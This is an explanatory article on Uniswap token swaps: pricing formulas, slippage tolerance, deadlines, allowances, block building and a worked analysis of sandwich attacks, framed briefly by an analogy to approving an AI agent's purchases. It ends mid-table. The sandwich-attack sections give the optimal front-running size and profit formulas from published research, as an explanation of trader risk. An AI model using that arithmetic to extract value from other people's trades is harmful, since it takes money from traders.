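# Slippage limits and deadlines in decentralized exchange swaps, and what they teach about approving an agent's purchases

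## What does a person approve by signing a token swap?

A decentralized exchange is a set of programs on a blockchain that lets people trade one digital token for another without handing their money to a broker. The blockchain's computers run these programs, called smart contracts, the same way whenever someone sends a valid instruction. Uniswap, on the Ethereum blockchain, is the best-known example.

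A swap is a single exchange of tokens. Before signing one, a person sees a quote, which is the output the swap would return if it executed at that moment. The swap executes later, usually within seconds, and the price may change in between. The signed instruction therefore includes a minimum output and a deadline, and the swap must fail if it can't meet both. A shopper who agrees to a price and leaves an AI agent to complete the purchase an hour later is in a similar position.

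### The pool and its quote

Most decentralized exchanges use an automated market maker, a contract that trades against a pool of tokens at a price set by a formula, instead of matching buyers with sellers as a stock exchange does. Other users, called liquidity providers, deposit both tokens of a pair in the pool and earn a fee on every trade. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in version 2 of Uniswap, which uses the rule x * y = k, where x and y are the pool's reserves of the two tokens. A trade must leave the product of the reserves unchanged, apart from the fee, which stays in the pool and makes the product grow slightly.

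Suppose a pool holds x of token X and y of token Y, and a trader pays in an amount d of X. The fee f comes off the input first, so only (1−f)d counts. For the product to hold, the reserve of Y must fall to xy / (x + (1−f)d), and the trader receives whatever has left the reserve:

output = y − xy / (x + (1−f)d) = y(1−f)d / (x + (1−f)d)

*Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2022) works through a swap of 10 X in a pool with reserves of 100 X and 100 Y and a fee of 0.3%. The fee leaves 9.97 X to be swapped, so the quoted output is 100 × 9.97 / 109.97, or 9.066 Y. A web page or wallet can calculate this quote for free by reading the reserves, and doing so commits nobody to a trade.

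A newcomer might have expected 10 Y, because the pool holds equal amounts of both tokens. *Uniswap v2 Core* (Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson, 2020) defines the pool's marginal price as the ratio of its reserves, here 1 Y for 1 X, but that price applies only to a vanishingly small trade. The fee accounts for 0.030 of the missing 0.934 Y. The other 0.904 is price impact, the amount lost because the swap itself worsens the price. Each unit of X paid in makes X more plentiful in the pool and Y scarcer. Price impact depends on the size of the trade relative to the reserves. In the same pool, a swap of 1 X returns 0.987 Y, a much better rate. In a pool with 10,000 of each token, 10 X would return 9.960 Y.

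After the swap of 10 X, the pool holds 110 X and 90.934 Y, and its marginal price has dropped to 0.827 Y for 1 X, which is where the next trader starts. If other markets still value the two tokens equally, arbitrageurs will soon buy the cheap X and push the price back up. This keeps the pool's price roughly in line with the wider market, even though the pool has no outside information.

After each trade, a Uniswap version 2 pool contract checks that the product of its reserves has not fallen, allowing for the fee. It contains no pricing function, as Uniswap explains in its design notes, so it does not work out a fair output for the trader. The check protects the liquidity providers, and a swap that paid the trader 1 Y for 10 X would pass it easily. Adams and colleagues left the protection of traders to a separate contract, the router, which most people's swaps go through. The router calculates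 amounts, moves the tokens, calls the pool, and enforces the minimum output and the deadline.

### The signature and the allowance

A wallet, the software that manages a person's keys, turns the chosen swap into a transaction and signs it with the person's private key. According to the ethereum.org guide *Transactions*, a transaction contains the sender's address, a destination, a counter that numbers the sender's transactions, any ether (Ethereum's own currency) to send, limits on the network fee, and a data field. For a swap, the destination is the router. The data field identifies the function to run and supplies its arguments: how much to pay in, which tokens to trade, who receives the output, the minimum, and the deadline. It does not include the quote of 9.066 Y, which the trader's software used only to calculate the minimum.

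Few people could check any of this by eye, because the data field is a string of hexadecimal digits. Ethereum developers call approving it unread "blind signing". Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, introduced clear signing as a remedy in 2023, and the Ethereum Foundation took over as its steward in May 2026. Developers publish a description of their contract's functions, and the wallet uses it to translate the arguments into words. In an example from the ethereum.org tutorial *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, the screen shows a payment of 1,000 USDC (a dollar-backed token), a minimum receipt of 0.42 WETH (ether in token form) and the name of the exchange. Clear signing changes only how the transaction is displayed. The trader sees the minimum rather than the quoted amount because the signed data don't include a quote.

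A swap that spends tokens also needs a separate permission, and people easily confuse the two. Each token is its own contract, with a ledger of who owns how much, and the router cannot move a person's X until that person has told the X contract to allow it. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) defines the standard form of this allowance. The owner calls `approve` with a spender and an amount, and the spender may then withdraw tokens "multiple times" until the total reaches that amount. The function takes no other arguments, so an allowance includes no price, expiry, or terms for what the owner should get in return.

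A person who allows the router 1,000 X and then swaps 10 X leaves it with permission to move another 990, which lasts until the owner overwrites it or the router uses it up. Such leftovers are common, according to Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *Temporary Approval Extension for ERC-20*, which offers an allowance that expires at the end of the transaction. The basic procedure also takes two transactions, one for the allowance and one for the swap. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-2612* lets the owner set the allowance with a signed message instead. Neither change adds a price to the allowance, so only the swap's own terms govern how much the owner receives. An allowance of exactly 10 X prevents the router from moving more than 10 X out of the wallet, whether the owner gets 9 Y or 1 Y in return.

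### From the mempool to a block

So far, only the trader's own software and the services it relies on have seen the swap. The wallet must now send it to someone who can put it in a block, the batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its record about every 12 seconds. The public route is through the mempool, where pending transactions wait and anyone can read a swap's details, including its size, direction and minimum. Searchers run bots that look there for pending transactions to profit from. According to the ethereum.org guide *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, they watch for large swaps in particular, and some carry out sandwich attacks, trading just before and just after a victim's swap.

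A transaction can instead go through a private channel, which passes it to one or more block builders without publishing it. Only the channel's operator and those builders can then see it. Often the trader has not consciously chosen either route. Canidio and Pahari (2025), in *Becoming Immutable*, point out that the wallet typically decides, and that the popular MetaMask wallet uses its own private service by default.

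The network selects a validator, a participant who has locked up at least 32 ether as a deposit, to be the proposer, who has the right to fill the next block. Proposers seldom fill blocks themselves. Block builders collect transactions from the mempool and private channels, put them in order and bid for the slot. An intermediary called a relay forwards the highest bid to the proposer, who signs a summary of the winning block before seeing what is in it. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 92.5% of blocks were made this way as of December 2025. A few firms therefore mostly decide what executes before a given swap. Canidio and Pahari report that the largest builder produces about half of all blocks and the top three more than 90%. Searchers cannot order a block, but they can send builders a bundle, which is a fixed sequence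 of transactions that may include somebody else's pending swap.

All this still runs on software outside Ethereum's protocol. An upgrade called Glamsterdam would make the division between proposers and builders part of the protocol, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Enters Final Devnet Phase With 200M Gas-Limit Target*. As of late November 2026, developers had scheduled it for a test network on December 15 but had not set a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

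To measure how much the builder's choice matters to an ordinary trader, Canidio and Pahari simulated 15,097 candidate blocks that builders had submitted through one relay during about eight minutes on December 3, 2024. Most of these blocks never became part of the chain, but simulating them showed what the same swap would have returned in each. For half of the users' swaps, at least two-thirds of the outcomes lay within 4.3 basis points (hundredths of one percent) of the swap's average price. For 7% of swaps, at least a third of the outcomes were more than 100 basis points away from it. Timing varied too, as 21% of user transactions appeared in some candidate block but missed the winning one and had to wait. Two traders who sign identical terms can therefore get different prices for reasons neither could have seen, though eight minutes of data from a single relay cannot establish how common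 such cases are in general.

### Execution and finality

When the swap runs, the router moves 10 X from the trader's account to the pool, and the pool pays out Y. If a check fails along the way, the contract reverts. *EIP-140* (Beregszaszi and Mushegian, 2017) specifies the instruction that does this, which stops execution and rolls back every change made so far. The trader therefore cannot pay the X without the pool paying out Y, because a failure in the second step also cancels the first. However, as Alchemy explains using a failed Uniswap swap, a reverted transaction can still take up space in a block, and the sender still pays the network fee for the computation.

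Ethereum has no procedure for reversing a swap that succeeds. According to Cyfrin's *The lifecycle of a transaction*, the block becomes final after two periods of about 6.4 minutes each, and from then on only an attack on the whole network, costing many billions of dollars, could alter it. A trader who regrets the price can only trade in the opposite direction. In the example pool, selling the 9.066 Y straight back would return about 9.946 X, so the round trip would cost 0.054 X and two network fees even if nobody else traded in between.

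### Slippage

Other people usually trade between the quote and execution. If somebody else swaps 1 X first, the example pool then holds 101 X and 99.013 Y, and the trader receives 8.896 Y for 10 X, which is 0.170 Y less than quoted. This difference between the quoted output and the output at execution is called slippage. It can also favour the trader. If the other person had sold 1 Y to the pool instead, the trader would have received 9.240 Y.

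Uniswap's *Swaps* distinguishes price impact, which a trader can assess before confirming, from slippage, which arises while the transaction is pending. Others use "slippage" more loosely. The programming school RareSkills, and at one point Adams and colleagues, apply it to the price movement that an order itself causes. The distinction matters for what a person can be said to have agreed to. Somebody who signs at 9.066 Y could have seen the 0.904 Y of price impact, because the quote already includes it, but not the 0.170 Y of slippage, which arose after they signed.

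The person checks the price before the contracts execute the swap. In between, other people trade against the pool and a builder chooses the swap's place in the block, but the person doesn't get to review the new price. Nobody is obliged to deliver the 9.066 Y shown on the screen. By signing, the person approves paying 10 X for any output at or above the minimum, in any block up to the deadline.

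## How do the minimum output and the deadline stop a stale swap?

Traders rarely type in a minimum output. They choose a slippage tolerance, the percentage below the quote that they will accept, and their software converts it into an amount:

minimum output = quote × (1 − tolerance)

With a quote of 9.066 Y and a tolerance of 1%, the minimum is 8.975 Y. Token contracts count in whole units, usually 10^18 per token, so the signed data contain an integer of about 8.975 × 10^18. Uniswap's *universal-router-sdk*, a toolkit for developers of swap interfaces, takes the tolerance as a setting and returns data ready for the trader to sign.

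The router receives the minimum output of 8.975 Y but not the quote or the slippage percentage, which stay in the trader's software. It therefore cannot check whether the minimum is 1% or 30% below an accurate quote, and it accepts a minimum of zero.

A minimum set as a percentage also moves with the quote until the trader signs. Suppose the trader sets 1% when the quote is 9.066 Y, which gives a minimum of 8.975 Y. If somebody else then trades and the quote refreshes to 8.896 Y, the minimum drops to 8.807 Y. If the trader had entered 8.975 Y directly, the minimum would have stayed there. Arc's *Set slippage tolerance or stop limit* describes a swap tool that accepts either a percentage or an exact amount, and uses the exact amount if a developer sets both.

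### The version 2 router's checks

Someone who knows how much they want to sell uses the router's exact-input function, `swapExactTokensForTokens`. Its arguments are the input amount, the minimum output, the path of tokens to trade through, the recipient, and the deadline, which is a Unix time (seconds since the start of 1970). The ethereum.org guide *Uniswap-v2 Contract Walk-Through* explains the code line by line.

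The router first compares the deadline with the timestamp of the block that contains the swap. If the timestamp is later than the deadline, the transaction reverts with the error `EXPIRED`, but if the two are equal, the check passes. The router then reads the pool's current reserves and calculates how much Y the input would buy, using the same formula as the quote. If the result is below the minimum, the transaction reverts with `INSUFFICIENT_OUTPUT_AMOUNT`. After both checks pass, the router moves the trader's X into the pool and specifies how much Y the pool should pay.

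In the example pool, if another trader swaps 0.5 X first, the router calculates 8.980 Y and the original swap goes ahead. The original trader receives all 8.980 Y, because the minimum only determines whether the swap happens. If the other trader swaps 1 X instead, the router calculates 8.896 Y and the original swap fails.

Anyone who bypasses the router loses these checks. A comment in the pool's code, which the tutorial *Swap* reproduces, warns that its swap function "should be called from a contract which performs important safety checks". The pool has its own `INSUFFICIENT_OUTPUT_AMOUNT` error, but it means only that the caller asked for no tokens.

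The router can also approve a swap that delivers too little, because it checks a calculated amount before any Y has arrived. Some tokens deduct a fee from every transfer. If Y deducted 2%, the router would calculate 9.066 Y and approve the swap, but the trader would receive 8.885 Y, less than the signed minimum. Uniswap's *Router02* lists separate functions for such tokens, and these functions compare the recipient's balance before and after the swap. The fee then counts against the trader's slippage tolerance, so Uniswap's *Why did my transaction fail?* tells people who trade these tokens to raise their tolerance.

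### Fixing the output instead of the input

Sometimes a trader needs a definite amount of the other token, for example to repay a loan. The function `swapTokensForExactTokens` fixes the output and puts a maximum on the input. The router works the pricing formula backwards:

input = x × output / ((1 − f) × (y − output))

Buying exactly 9 Y from the example pool takes 100 × 9 / (0.997 × 91), or 9.920 X. With a 1% tolerance, the trader's software signs a maximum of 10.019 X. If someone else swaps 1 X first, the same 9 Y costs 10.129 X, and the transaction reverts with `EXCESSIVE_INPUT_AMOUNT`. If nothing changes, the trader pays 9.920 X and keeps the rest. Most shopping takes this form, since the buyer wants a particular item and will pay up to some limit.

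The form of the swap also affects the allowance. An exact-output swap is only sure to execute if the allowance covers its maximum input, here 10.019 X. If nothing disturbs the swap, 0.099 X of that allowance is left unused. An exact-input swap's allowance can match its input exactly, and RareSkills expects most people to prefer exact input for this reason. It also says that contracts that trade on Uniswap may need both forms.

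### Versions 3 and 4 and the Universal Router

In version 3, liquidity providers can confine their deposits to chosen price ranges, so a large swap may cross several ranges with different amounts of liquidity. According to the code in Alchemy's *SwapRouter*, the router checks the deadline, carries out the swap without calculating the output in advance, and then compares the output that the pool returns with the minimum. If the output is too low, the transaction reverts, which undoes the completed swap.

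Version 4 keeps all its pools in one contract and lets a pool's creator attach a hook, which is code that runs before and after each swap. In Uniswap's *IV4Router*, the terms of a swap include a minimum output or a maximum input but no deadline. The deadline comes from the Universal Router, a newer contract that Uniswap recommends for version 4 and that can also trade in version 2 and 3 pools. Uniswap's example for developers includes the minimum in both the instruction to swap and the later instruction to collect the output.

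| Route | Output below the minimum | Input above the maximum | Past the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 router | `INSUFFICIENT_OUTPUT_AMOUNT` | `EXCESSIVE_INPUT_AMOUNT` | `EXPIRED` |
| Version 3 router | `Too little received` | `Too much requested` | `Transaction too old` |
| Universal Router, version 4 pool | `V4TooLittleReceived` | `V4TooMuchRequested` | `TransactionDeadlinePassed` |

The deadline error in the last row appears in code that Fraxscan publishes for a modified copy of the Universal Router. These errors can confuse users. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, a user asked why their swaps had failed with `V2TooLittleReceived`, the Universal Router's error for version 2 pools, even though they had offered a high enough network fee. The answer was that the fee was irrelevant and the slippage setting was too tight for the actual price movement.

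Uniswap's Universal Router runs a list of commands and lets developers loosen the limits in two ways. Its `execute` function has one version with a deadline and one without. According to Uniswap's *Technical Reference*, both process commands identically, but the version without a deadline never reverts because of the time. Developers can also mark a command with an allow-revert flag, which Uniswap's *Universal Router Commands* describes as a way to get partial fills. If a flagged swap misses its minimum, the router undoes only that swap and continues with the remaining commands instead of canceling the whole transaction.

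Many swaps pass through more than one pool, for example from X to WETH and then from WETH to Y. The routers apply the signed minimum to the final output, so a bad price in one pool can go unnoticed if a good enough price in the other makes up for it. In April 2026, Uniswap merged a change to the Universal Router, *feat: Universal Router v2.1.1* (gretzke, 2026), that adds an optional price limit for each pool on the route. A developer could then set a tight limit for a swap between two dollar-backed tokens and a looser one for the next pool. Without these limits, only the overall minimum applies. The merged code defines each limit as the lowest acceptable output per unit of input, but Uniswap's toolkit describes it as the highest acceptable input per unit of output, so a developer who followed the toolkit's description would sign the wrong number.

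### Version 3's price limit

The version 3 router also accepts a field called `sqrtPriceLimitX96`, the square root of a price in a fixed-point format. Uniswap explains that this field limits how far the swap may push the pool's marginal price. It is easy to confuse with a minimum output, which sets the least the trader may receive in total.

Missing the minimum output cancels a swap, but reaching the price limit stops it partway. According to a code comment in *wp-evm-v3-core 0.1.7*, a third-party reimplementation of the version 3 pool on Docs.rs, an exact-input swap that hits the price limit may use less than the full input.

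Suppose a version 3 pool has the same reserves as the example pool, with its liquidity spread over all prices. Swapping 10 X would lower the marginal price of X from 1 Y to 0.827 Y. With a price limit of 0.9 Y, the pool would stop after taking 5.426 X and paying out 5.132 Y, and the other 4.574 X would stay in the trader's wallet. The trader's average price would be 0.946 Y, better than the limit, because the marginal price would reach 0.9 Y only at the end of the trade.

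If the same transaction had a minimum of 8.975 Y, the router would revert it because 5.132 Y is below that minimum. The minimum is a fixed total, and the router does not scale it down for a partial fill. For exact-output swaps, the version 3 router normally checks that the trader receives the full amount requested, but it skips this check if the trader has set a price limit. A swap for "exactly" 9 Y could then deliver less, provided that the input stayed below its maximum.

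Few swaps depend on the price limit. A value of zero turns it off, and the version 3 router always passes zero when a route has several pools. Neither the Universal Router's version 3 commands nor the version 4 swap terms include a field for it. The per-pool limits added in 2026 are a different mechanism that checks the average price in each pool and reverts the swap if that price is too low.

### What a failed swap costs

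A trader whose swap fails still pays the network fee for the computation done before the revert. The fee is lower in version 2, where the router makes its checks before moving any tokens, than in version 3, where the router usually completes the trade before checking the output. For example, a failed swap that used 100,000 units of computation (gas) at a price of one billionth of an ether each would cost 0.0001 ether. The fee does not depend on the size of the trade, so it is a larger share of a small swap.

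The trader also has to sign again to retry the swap. Even a reverted transaction uses up its number in the sender's sequence, so nobody can resubmit the same signed swap later in the hope of a better price. The trader's software has to fetch a new quote and calculate a new minimum, and the trader can check the new price before approving it.

A builder can still include a swap in a block after its deadline, because the deadline is an argument inside the data field and only the router checks it. The swap then reverts with `EXPIRED`, and the trader pays the fee. Until a builder includes the swap or the trader replaces it, any later transaction from the same account has to wait, because Ethereum executes an account's transactions in the order they are numbered.

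### Cancelling or replacing a pending swap

Ethereum has no instruction for withdrawing a pending transaction, so the sender can only sign a competing one. *Uniswap-v2 Contract Walk-Through* explains that a sender whose fee was too low can submit another transaction with the same number and a higher fee. Only one transaction can use each number, so whichever enters a block first makes the other invalid. A trader can replace a pending swap by signing a new one with an up-to-date minimum, or cancel it by signing a harmless transaction, such as a transfer of zero ether to their own address.

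The trader pays a network fee for the replacement, which may still fail. A builder who has the old swap can include it before the new transaction arrives, or can choose it because it is worth more to the builder than the higher fee. Withdrawing the router's allowance is no safer. If the withdrawal has the next transaction number, it can't execute until after the swap it was meant to stop. It works only if it uses the same number as the swap, which makes it another replacement.

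A person who has signed a swap cannot count on cancelling it, because the cancellation must be processed before the swap. Only the deadline ends the approval regardless of which transaction is processed first.

### Why a minimum goes out of date

The trader set the minimum at 8.975 Y because that was 1% below the market price at the time of signing. The swap cannot pay less than that whether it executes in ten seconds or ten days, but the market moves in the meantime, so the minimum may no longer be 1% below the market price.

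Suppose X gains value while the swap is pending, so the same 10 X would now return 9.519 Y, 5% more than before. The signed minimum is still 8.975 Y. The gap between that minimum and what an undisturbed swap would return has grown from 0.091 Y to 0.544 Y, which raises the trader's tolerance from the 1% they chose to 5.7%.

In general, if the quote was Q, the tolerance s, and the output has since risen by a fraction m, then

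gap = Q(1 + m) − Q(1 − s) = Q(m + s)

A tighter tolerance reduces only the s in this sum. At 0.5%, the gap in the example would still have reached 0.499 Y.

An undisturbed swap would pay the trader the full 9.519 Y, because the router passes on whatever the pool returns. The trader loses money only if somebody exploits the gap, for instance by pushing the price down just before the swap in a sandwich attack. RareSkills warns that a malicious block builder could "hold on" to old swaps and execute them when they would help move a price or sell tokens to the trader on bad terms.

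A minimum output does not stop a swap whose terms have become too generous to other people. Uniswap version 2 gives liquidity providers limits in both directions. They sign a minimum for each of the two tokens they deposit, and because the deposit must match the pool's current ratio, the two minimums set both a lower and an upper limit on the price. *Uniswap-v2 Contract Walk-Through* gives the example of a provider who offers up to 1,000 of each token with minimums of 900 and 800, so the deposit succeeds only while the exchange rate is between 0.9 and 1.25. The guide's reason is that a large price movement may reflect news, and providers would want to decide for themselves how to respond. The same reasoning applies to swaps, but the router has no argument for rejecting a suspiciously high output. Such a limit would also cancel swaps that were about to give the trader a better price. The deadline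 is a cruder safeguard that stops old swaps whichever way the market has moved.

### The waiting swap as an option

In finance, a call option is the right, without the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price until a fixed date. A pending swap gives a similar right to whoever controls when it executes. The trader has agreed to sell 10 X for as little as 8.975 Y until the deadline, so the builder can execute the swap if X rises and ignore it if X falls. Buyers of ordinary options pay for this right in advance, but the trader receives nothing for it. Economists describe limit orders on stock exchanges similarly, because an order left at an old price is a free option for anyone who notices that the market has moved.

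The value of an option depends on how far the price is likely to move before it expires. If price changes roughly follow a normal distribution, the average favourable move, counting every unfavourable move as zero, is

0.4 × volatility × √time

where volatility is the standard deviation of a year's price changes, time is in years, and 0.4 is approximately 1/√(2π). At a volatility of 70%, which is an assumption for illustration, this comes to 0.017% over the 12 seconds between blocks, 0.21% over 30 minutes and 1.5% over a day.

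The trader's tolerance adds to this, because the minimum was already below the market when the trader signed. Let v stand for volatility × √time. If the swap executes at the end of the wait, and the gap counts as zero whenever the price has fallen so far that the swap would fail, the expected gap as a share of the original quote is

s × Φ(s/v) + v × φ(s/v)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution.

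| Wait | Average favourable move | Expected gap at 0.5% tolerance | Expected gap at 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 0.017% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| 30 minutes | 0.21% | 0.55% | 1.01% |
| 1 day | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 30 days | 8.0% | 8.3% | 8.5% |

Over half an hour, the tolerance accounts for nearly all of the gap, because price falls narrow it almost as much, on average, as rises widen it. After a day, the expected gap at a 1% tolerance has doubled, and after a month the trader's choice of tolerance makes little difference to its size.

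These figures are a rough guide to what is at stake. Nobody could collect the full amount, because anyone who pushes the pool's price down to the trader's minimum pays the pool's fee on their own trades. But crypto prices jump more often than a normal distribution implies, so the danger over short waits is somewhat greater than the table shows.

The value of the option also depends on how many builders have the swap. If the swap is in the public mempool, a builder who holds it back gives up the network fee and may lose the swap to a competitor 12 seconds later. Deliberate delay is more plausible when the swap went through a private channel to only one or two builders. A swap can also go stale without anyone intending it. If the trader's fee is too low, builders leave the swap out until the network is quieter, and by then the minimum output may be far below the market rate.

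### Default deadlines

Uniswap's interface sets a default tolerance of 0.5% and a deadline of 30 minutes. Thirty minutes is about 150 blocks, while most swaps take only a few seconds. Uniswap says a swap may miss the deadline if the trader sets the limit on network costs too low. A code example in Uniswap's toolkit uses 20 minutes, or about 100 blocks. RareSkills recommends a deadline "on the order of minutes", just long enough for the swap to execute when the network is congested.

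A shorter deadline leaves less time for the price to move, but more swaps fail in busy periods, and each failure can cost a fee and requires another signature. Under the table's assumptions, cutting Uniswap's default from 30 minutes to five would reduce the expected gap by about 0.05% of the trade. Having some deadline matters far more than having a very short one. Developers can defeat the check by passing the largest possible number as the deadline, or by having a contract fill in the current time when the swap executes. A swap sent through the Universal Router function that takes no deadline remains executable until another transaction uses its transaction number.

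## How does a sandwich attack profit from a loose minimum?

A sandwich attacker buys a token just before the victim does, which raises the price the victim pays. The victim's swap pushes the price up further, and the attacker immediately sells at the higher price. Traders call the attacker's first trade front-running and the second back-running.

### The attack on the example pool

A trader signs a swap of 10 X with a quote of 9.066 Y and a tolerance of 1%, which sets the minimum at 8.975 Y. An attacker sees the swap in the mempool and sends a builder a bundle that places one trade before the swap and one after it. In Heimbach and Wattenhofer's calculation, the attacker first buys 0.524 Y for 0.529 X. The victim then pays 10 X and receives exactly the minimum, 8.975 Y. Finally, the attacker sells the 0.524 Y for 0.635 X, for a gain of 0.106 X before network fees.

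| After | X in the pool | Y in the pool | Marginal price of 1 Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 100.000 | 100.000 | 1.000 X |
| The attacker's purchase | 100.529 | 99.476 | 1.011 X |
| The victim's swap | 110.529 | 90.500 | 1.221 X |
| The attacker's sale | 109.894 | 91.025 | 1.207 X |

The attacker's purchase raises the price of Y by about 1%, and the victim's much larger swap raises it by another 21%. The attacker profits by buying before the victim does, paying 1.008 X per Y on average and selling at 1.211 X.

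The router's check passes because 8.975 Y is not below the minimum, and the victim's wallet reports a successful swap even though the victim got the worst outcome the limit allowed. The same attack can work on an exact-output swap, where the attacker instead drives the cost up to the signed maximum. The buyer of exactly 9 Y would pay 10.019 X instead of 9.920 X.

### How much the attacker buys

The attacker can spend at most 0.529 X on the first purchase. If the attacker spent 0.6 X, the router would calculate an output of 8.963 Y for the victim, which is below the victim's minimum, and revert the swap. Without the victim's purchase to raise the price of Y, the attacker would lose about 0.004 X in pool fees by selling the Y back.

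Heimbach and Wattenhofer prove that the attacker's best input is the smaller of two amounts: the largest input that the victim's minimum permits, here 0.529 X, and the input the attacker would choose if the victim had set no minimum.

That second amount is finite because of the pool fee. The attacker cannot gain more than the 10 X that the victim pays in, but the fees on the attacker's own two trades keep growing with their size. Naviglio, Tarantelli and Lillo (2025), in *A Sea of Coins*, derive an approximation for the best unlimited input:

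best unlimited input ≈ d/f − x

where d is the victim's input, f the pool fee and x the pool's reserve of the token the victim pays in. For the example this gives 10/0.003 − 100, or about 3,233 X, which is 32 times the pool's reserve. The attacker would gain about 9.4 X, and the victim would receive 0.009 Y for 10 X.

The attacker's profit rises with the size of the first purchase up to this optimum and falls beyond it. If the victim's minimum limits the first purchase to less than the optimum, the attacker profits most by buying as much as the minimum allows. In the example, the attacker would buy less than that only if the victim's tolerance were above about 99.9%.

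### The profit formula

Without pool fees, Heimbach and Wattenhofer show that the attacker's profit is

profit = ds(d + x) / (ds + x)

where s is the tolerance. The result follows from counting the tokens in the pool. The attacker sells back all the Y they bought, so the only Y that leaves the pool for good is the victim's minimum, (1 − s)yd/(x + d). That leaves y(x + ds)/(x + d) of Y in the pool. Since the product of the reserves cannot change without fees, the pool must end with x(x + d)/(x + ds) of X. It would hold x + d, the original reserve plus the victim's payment, if the attacker had taken nothing. The attacker's profit is the difference:

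(x + d) − x(x + d)/(x + ds) = ds(d + x)/(ds + x)

For the example, this comes to 11/100.1, or 0.110 X. Pool fees on the attacker's two trades reduce it to 0.106 X.

When the swap is small compared with the pool, the formula is close to ds, the victim's input multiplied by the tolerance. Doubling the tolerance therefore roughly doubles what an attacker can take. A stale minimum has the same effect as a loose one. When a 5% rise in the price of X widens the trader's 1% tolerance to 5.7%, the attacker's gain after pool fees rises from 0.106 X to about 0.60 X.

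### Profit and the victim's loss

Heimbach and Wattenhofer also prove that the attacker's profit cannot exceed the victim's loss. Comparing the two requires an exchange rate, because the victim's loss is in Y and the attacker's profit is in X.

Without fees, the attack leaves the pool with 0.091 Y more and 0.110 X less than an ordinary swap would have. The result is the same as if the attacker had waited for an ordinary swap to finish and then sold the pool the 0.091 Y that the victim did not receive. Y's price falls as it is sold, so the attacker cannot receive more for this Y than it was worth at the pool's price when the sale began. Heimbach and Wattenhofer use the pool's price just after the victim's swap to value the victim's loss at 0.111 X, slightly more than the attacker's profit of 0.110 X.

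But that price is temporary. If other markets still trade the two tokens one for one, the missing Y is worth only 0.091 X, and the attacker has gained more than the victim lost. Arbitrageurs would otherwise have earned the extra 0.019 X by bringing the pool back to the market price. The bound therefore holds at the pool's price but can fail at the market price, and the difference grows with the size of the swap.

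An attacker can also take the arbitrage profit created by the swap's price impact. *Maximizing Extractable Value from Automated Market Makers* (Bartoletti, Chiang and Lluch Lafuente, 2021) gives the example of a fee-free pool with 100 units of each of two tokens, each unit worth $1,000. A user swaps 20 units of the first token for at least 15 of the second. The attacker front-runs the swap so that the user gets exactly 15, then sells enough of the second token to return the pool to its starting point. The attacker gains $5,000. An undisturbed swap would have returned 16.67 units, so only $1,667 of this comes from the user's loose minimum. The other $3,333 is price impact, which the user would have lost to arbitrageurs anyway, so counting the attacker's whole profit as harm from the attack would triple the apparent harm.

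### Why small swaps are not worth attacking

The attacker needs the victim to move the price by more than the pool charges for two trades. A swap of d raises the price of Y by a fraction of about 2d/x, and the attacker pays the fee f on the way in and again on the way out. The attack can therefore make money only if 2d/x is greater than 2f, or

d > fx

as Naviglio and colleagues also find. With a fee of 0.3%, the victim's swap must exceed about 0.3% of the pool's reserve. In the example pool the threshold is 0.3 X. A swap of 0.2 X would raise the price of Y by about 0.4%, while the attacker would pay 0.6% in fees. Somebody who attacked it with 0.529 X would lose about 0.001 X, however loose the victim's minimum was.

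The threshold depends on the pool as much as on the swap. A $5,000 swap is safe from this attack in a pool with $10 million of each token, where the threshold is $30,000, but not in one with $100,000 of each, where it is $300. Naviglio and colleagues studied 17,194 newly created tokens, whose pools are usually small, and estimated that 90% of the sellable ones with at least 100 swaps had at least one sandwich attack. They counted opposite trades of similar size in the same block as attacks, so the estimate may include some trades that were not.

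Network fees raise the threshold a little further, because the attacker pays for two transactions. Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges*, calculated the smallest swap that an attacker could profit from in a Uniswap pool that held 7,378 ether in November 2019. With a pool fee of 0.3%, a tolerance of 0.5% and network fees of 0.01 ether, the victim had to trade at least 24.26 ether. The pool fee accounts for about 22 ether of that minimum. Profit grows quickly above the threshold. An attacker would have made 0.01 ether from a swap of 25 ether and 0.14 ether from a swap of 50.

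### The first live tests

Zhou and colleagues built the first formal model of the attack and tried it on the main Ethereum network. They attacked only their own swaps, in a pool that held about $3.50. Their software watched the mempool, noticed each swap within half a second on average, and sent the attacking trades less than a fifth of a second later. They had no help from miners, who chose and ordered transactions at the time. About 79% of blocks ordered transactions by the fee offered per unit of computation, so an attacker could usually place one trade before a swap by offering one wei (the smallest unit of ether) more than the swap did, and another after it by offering one wei less.

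In 11 of the first 20 attempts, all three trades executed in the right order in one block. In another eight, the attacker's sale went into a later block than the victim's swap. The one failed attempt targeted a swap that had spent only 1.7 seconds in the mempool.

The next 20 attempts tested a different attack, and all of them succeeded. In this attack, a liquidity provider withdraws tokens just before the victim's swap, which increases the swap's price impact. After the swap, the attacker puts the liquidity back and trades to restore their original mix of tokens. In the 100/100 pool, withdrawing a tenth of the reserves would cut the victim's output to about 8.975 Y, the same minimum that the ordinary attack reaches. Anyone who can affect the price, by trading or otherwise, can therefore try to push a trader's output down to the minimum.

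Only one of the 40 attempts failed outright, but success was easier because the network was not congested, the pool was almost inactive, and no rival was after the same swaps. The tests showed that an outsider could get the timing right, but they were too small to establish that attackers could profit regularly. Later measurements of real attacks address that question.

### A swap with no limit

*Conceptual Flaws of Decentralized Automated Market Making* (Park 2022, published in *Management Science* in 2023) shows what happens when the victim sets no limit. Its example, which ignores fees, uses a Uniswap pool that held about 38,100 ether and 118 million USDC in February 2022. The victim buys exactly 100 ether, which would normally cost about $310,500, and will pay any price.

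| Ether the attacker buys first | Profit without fees | Profit with a 0.3% pool fee |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,639 | −$225 |
| 1,000 | almost $17,000 | −$1,600 |
| 10,000 | $261,000 | $75,000 |

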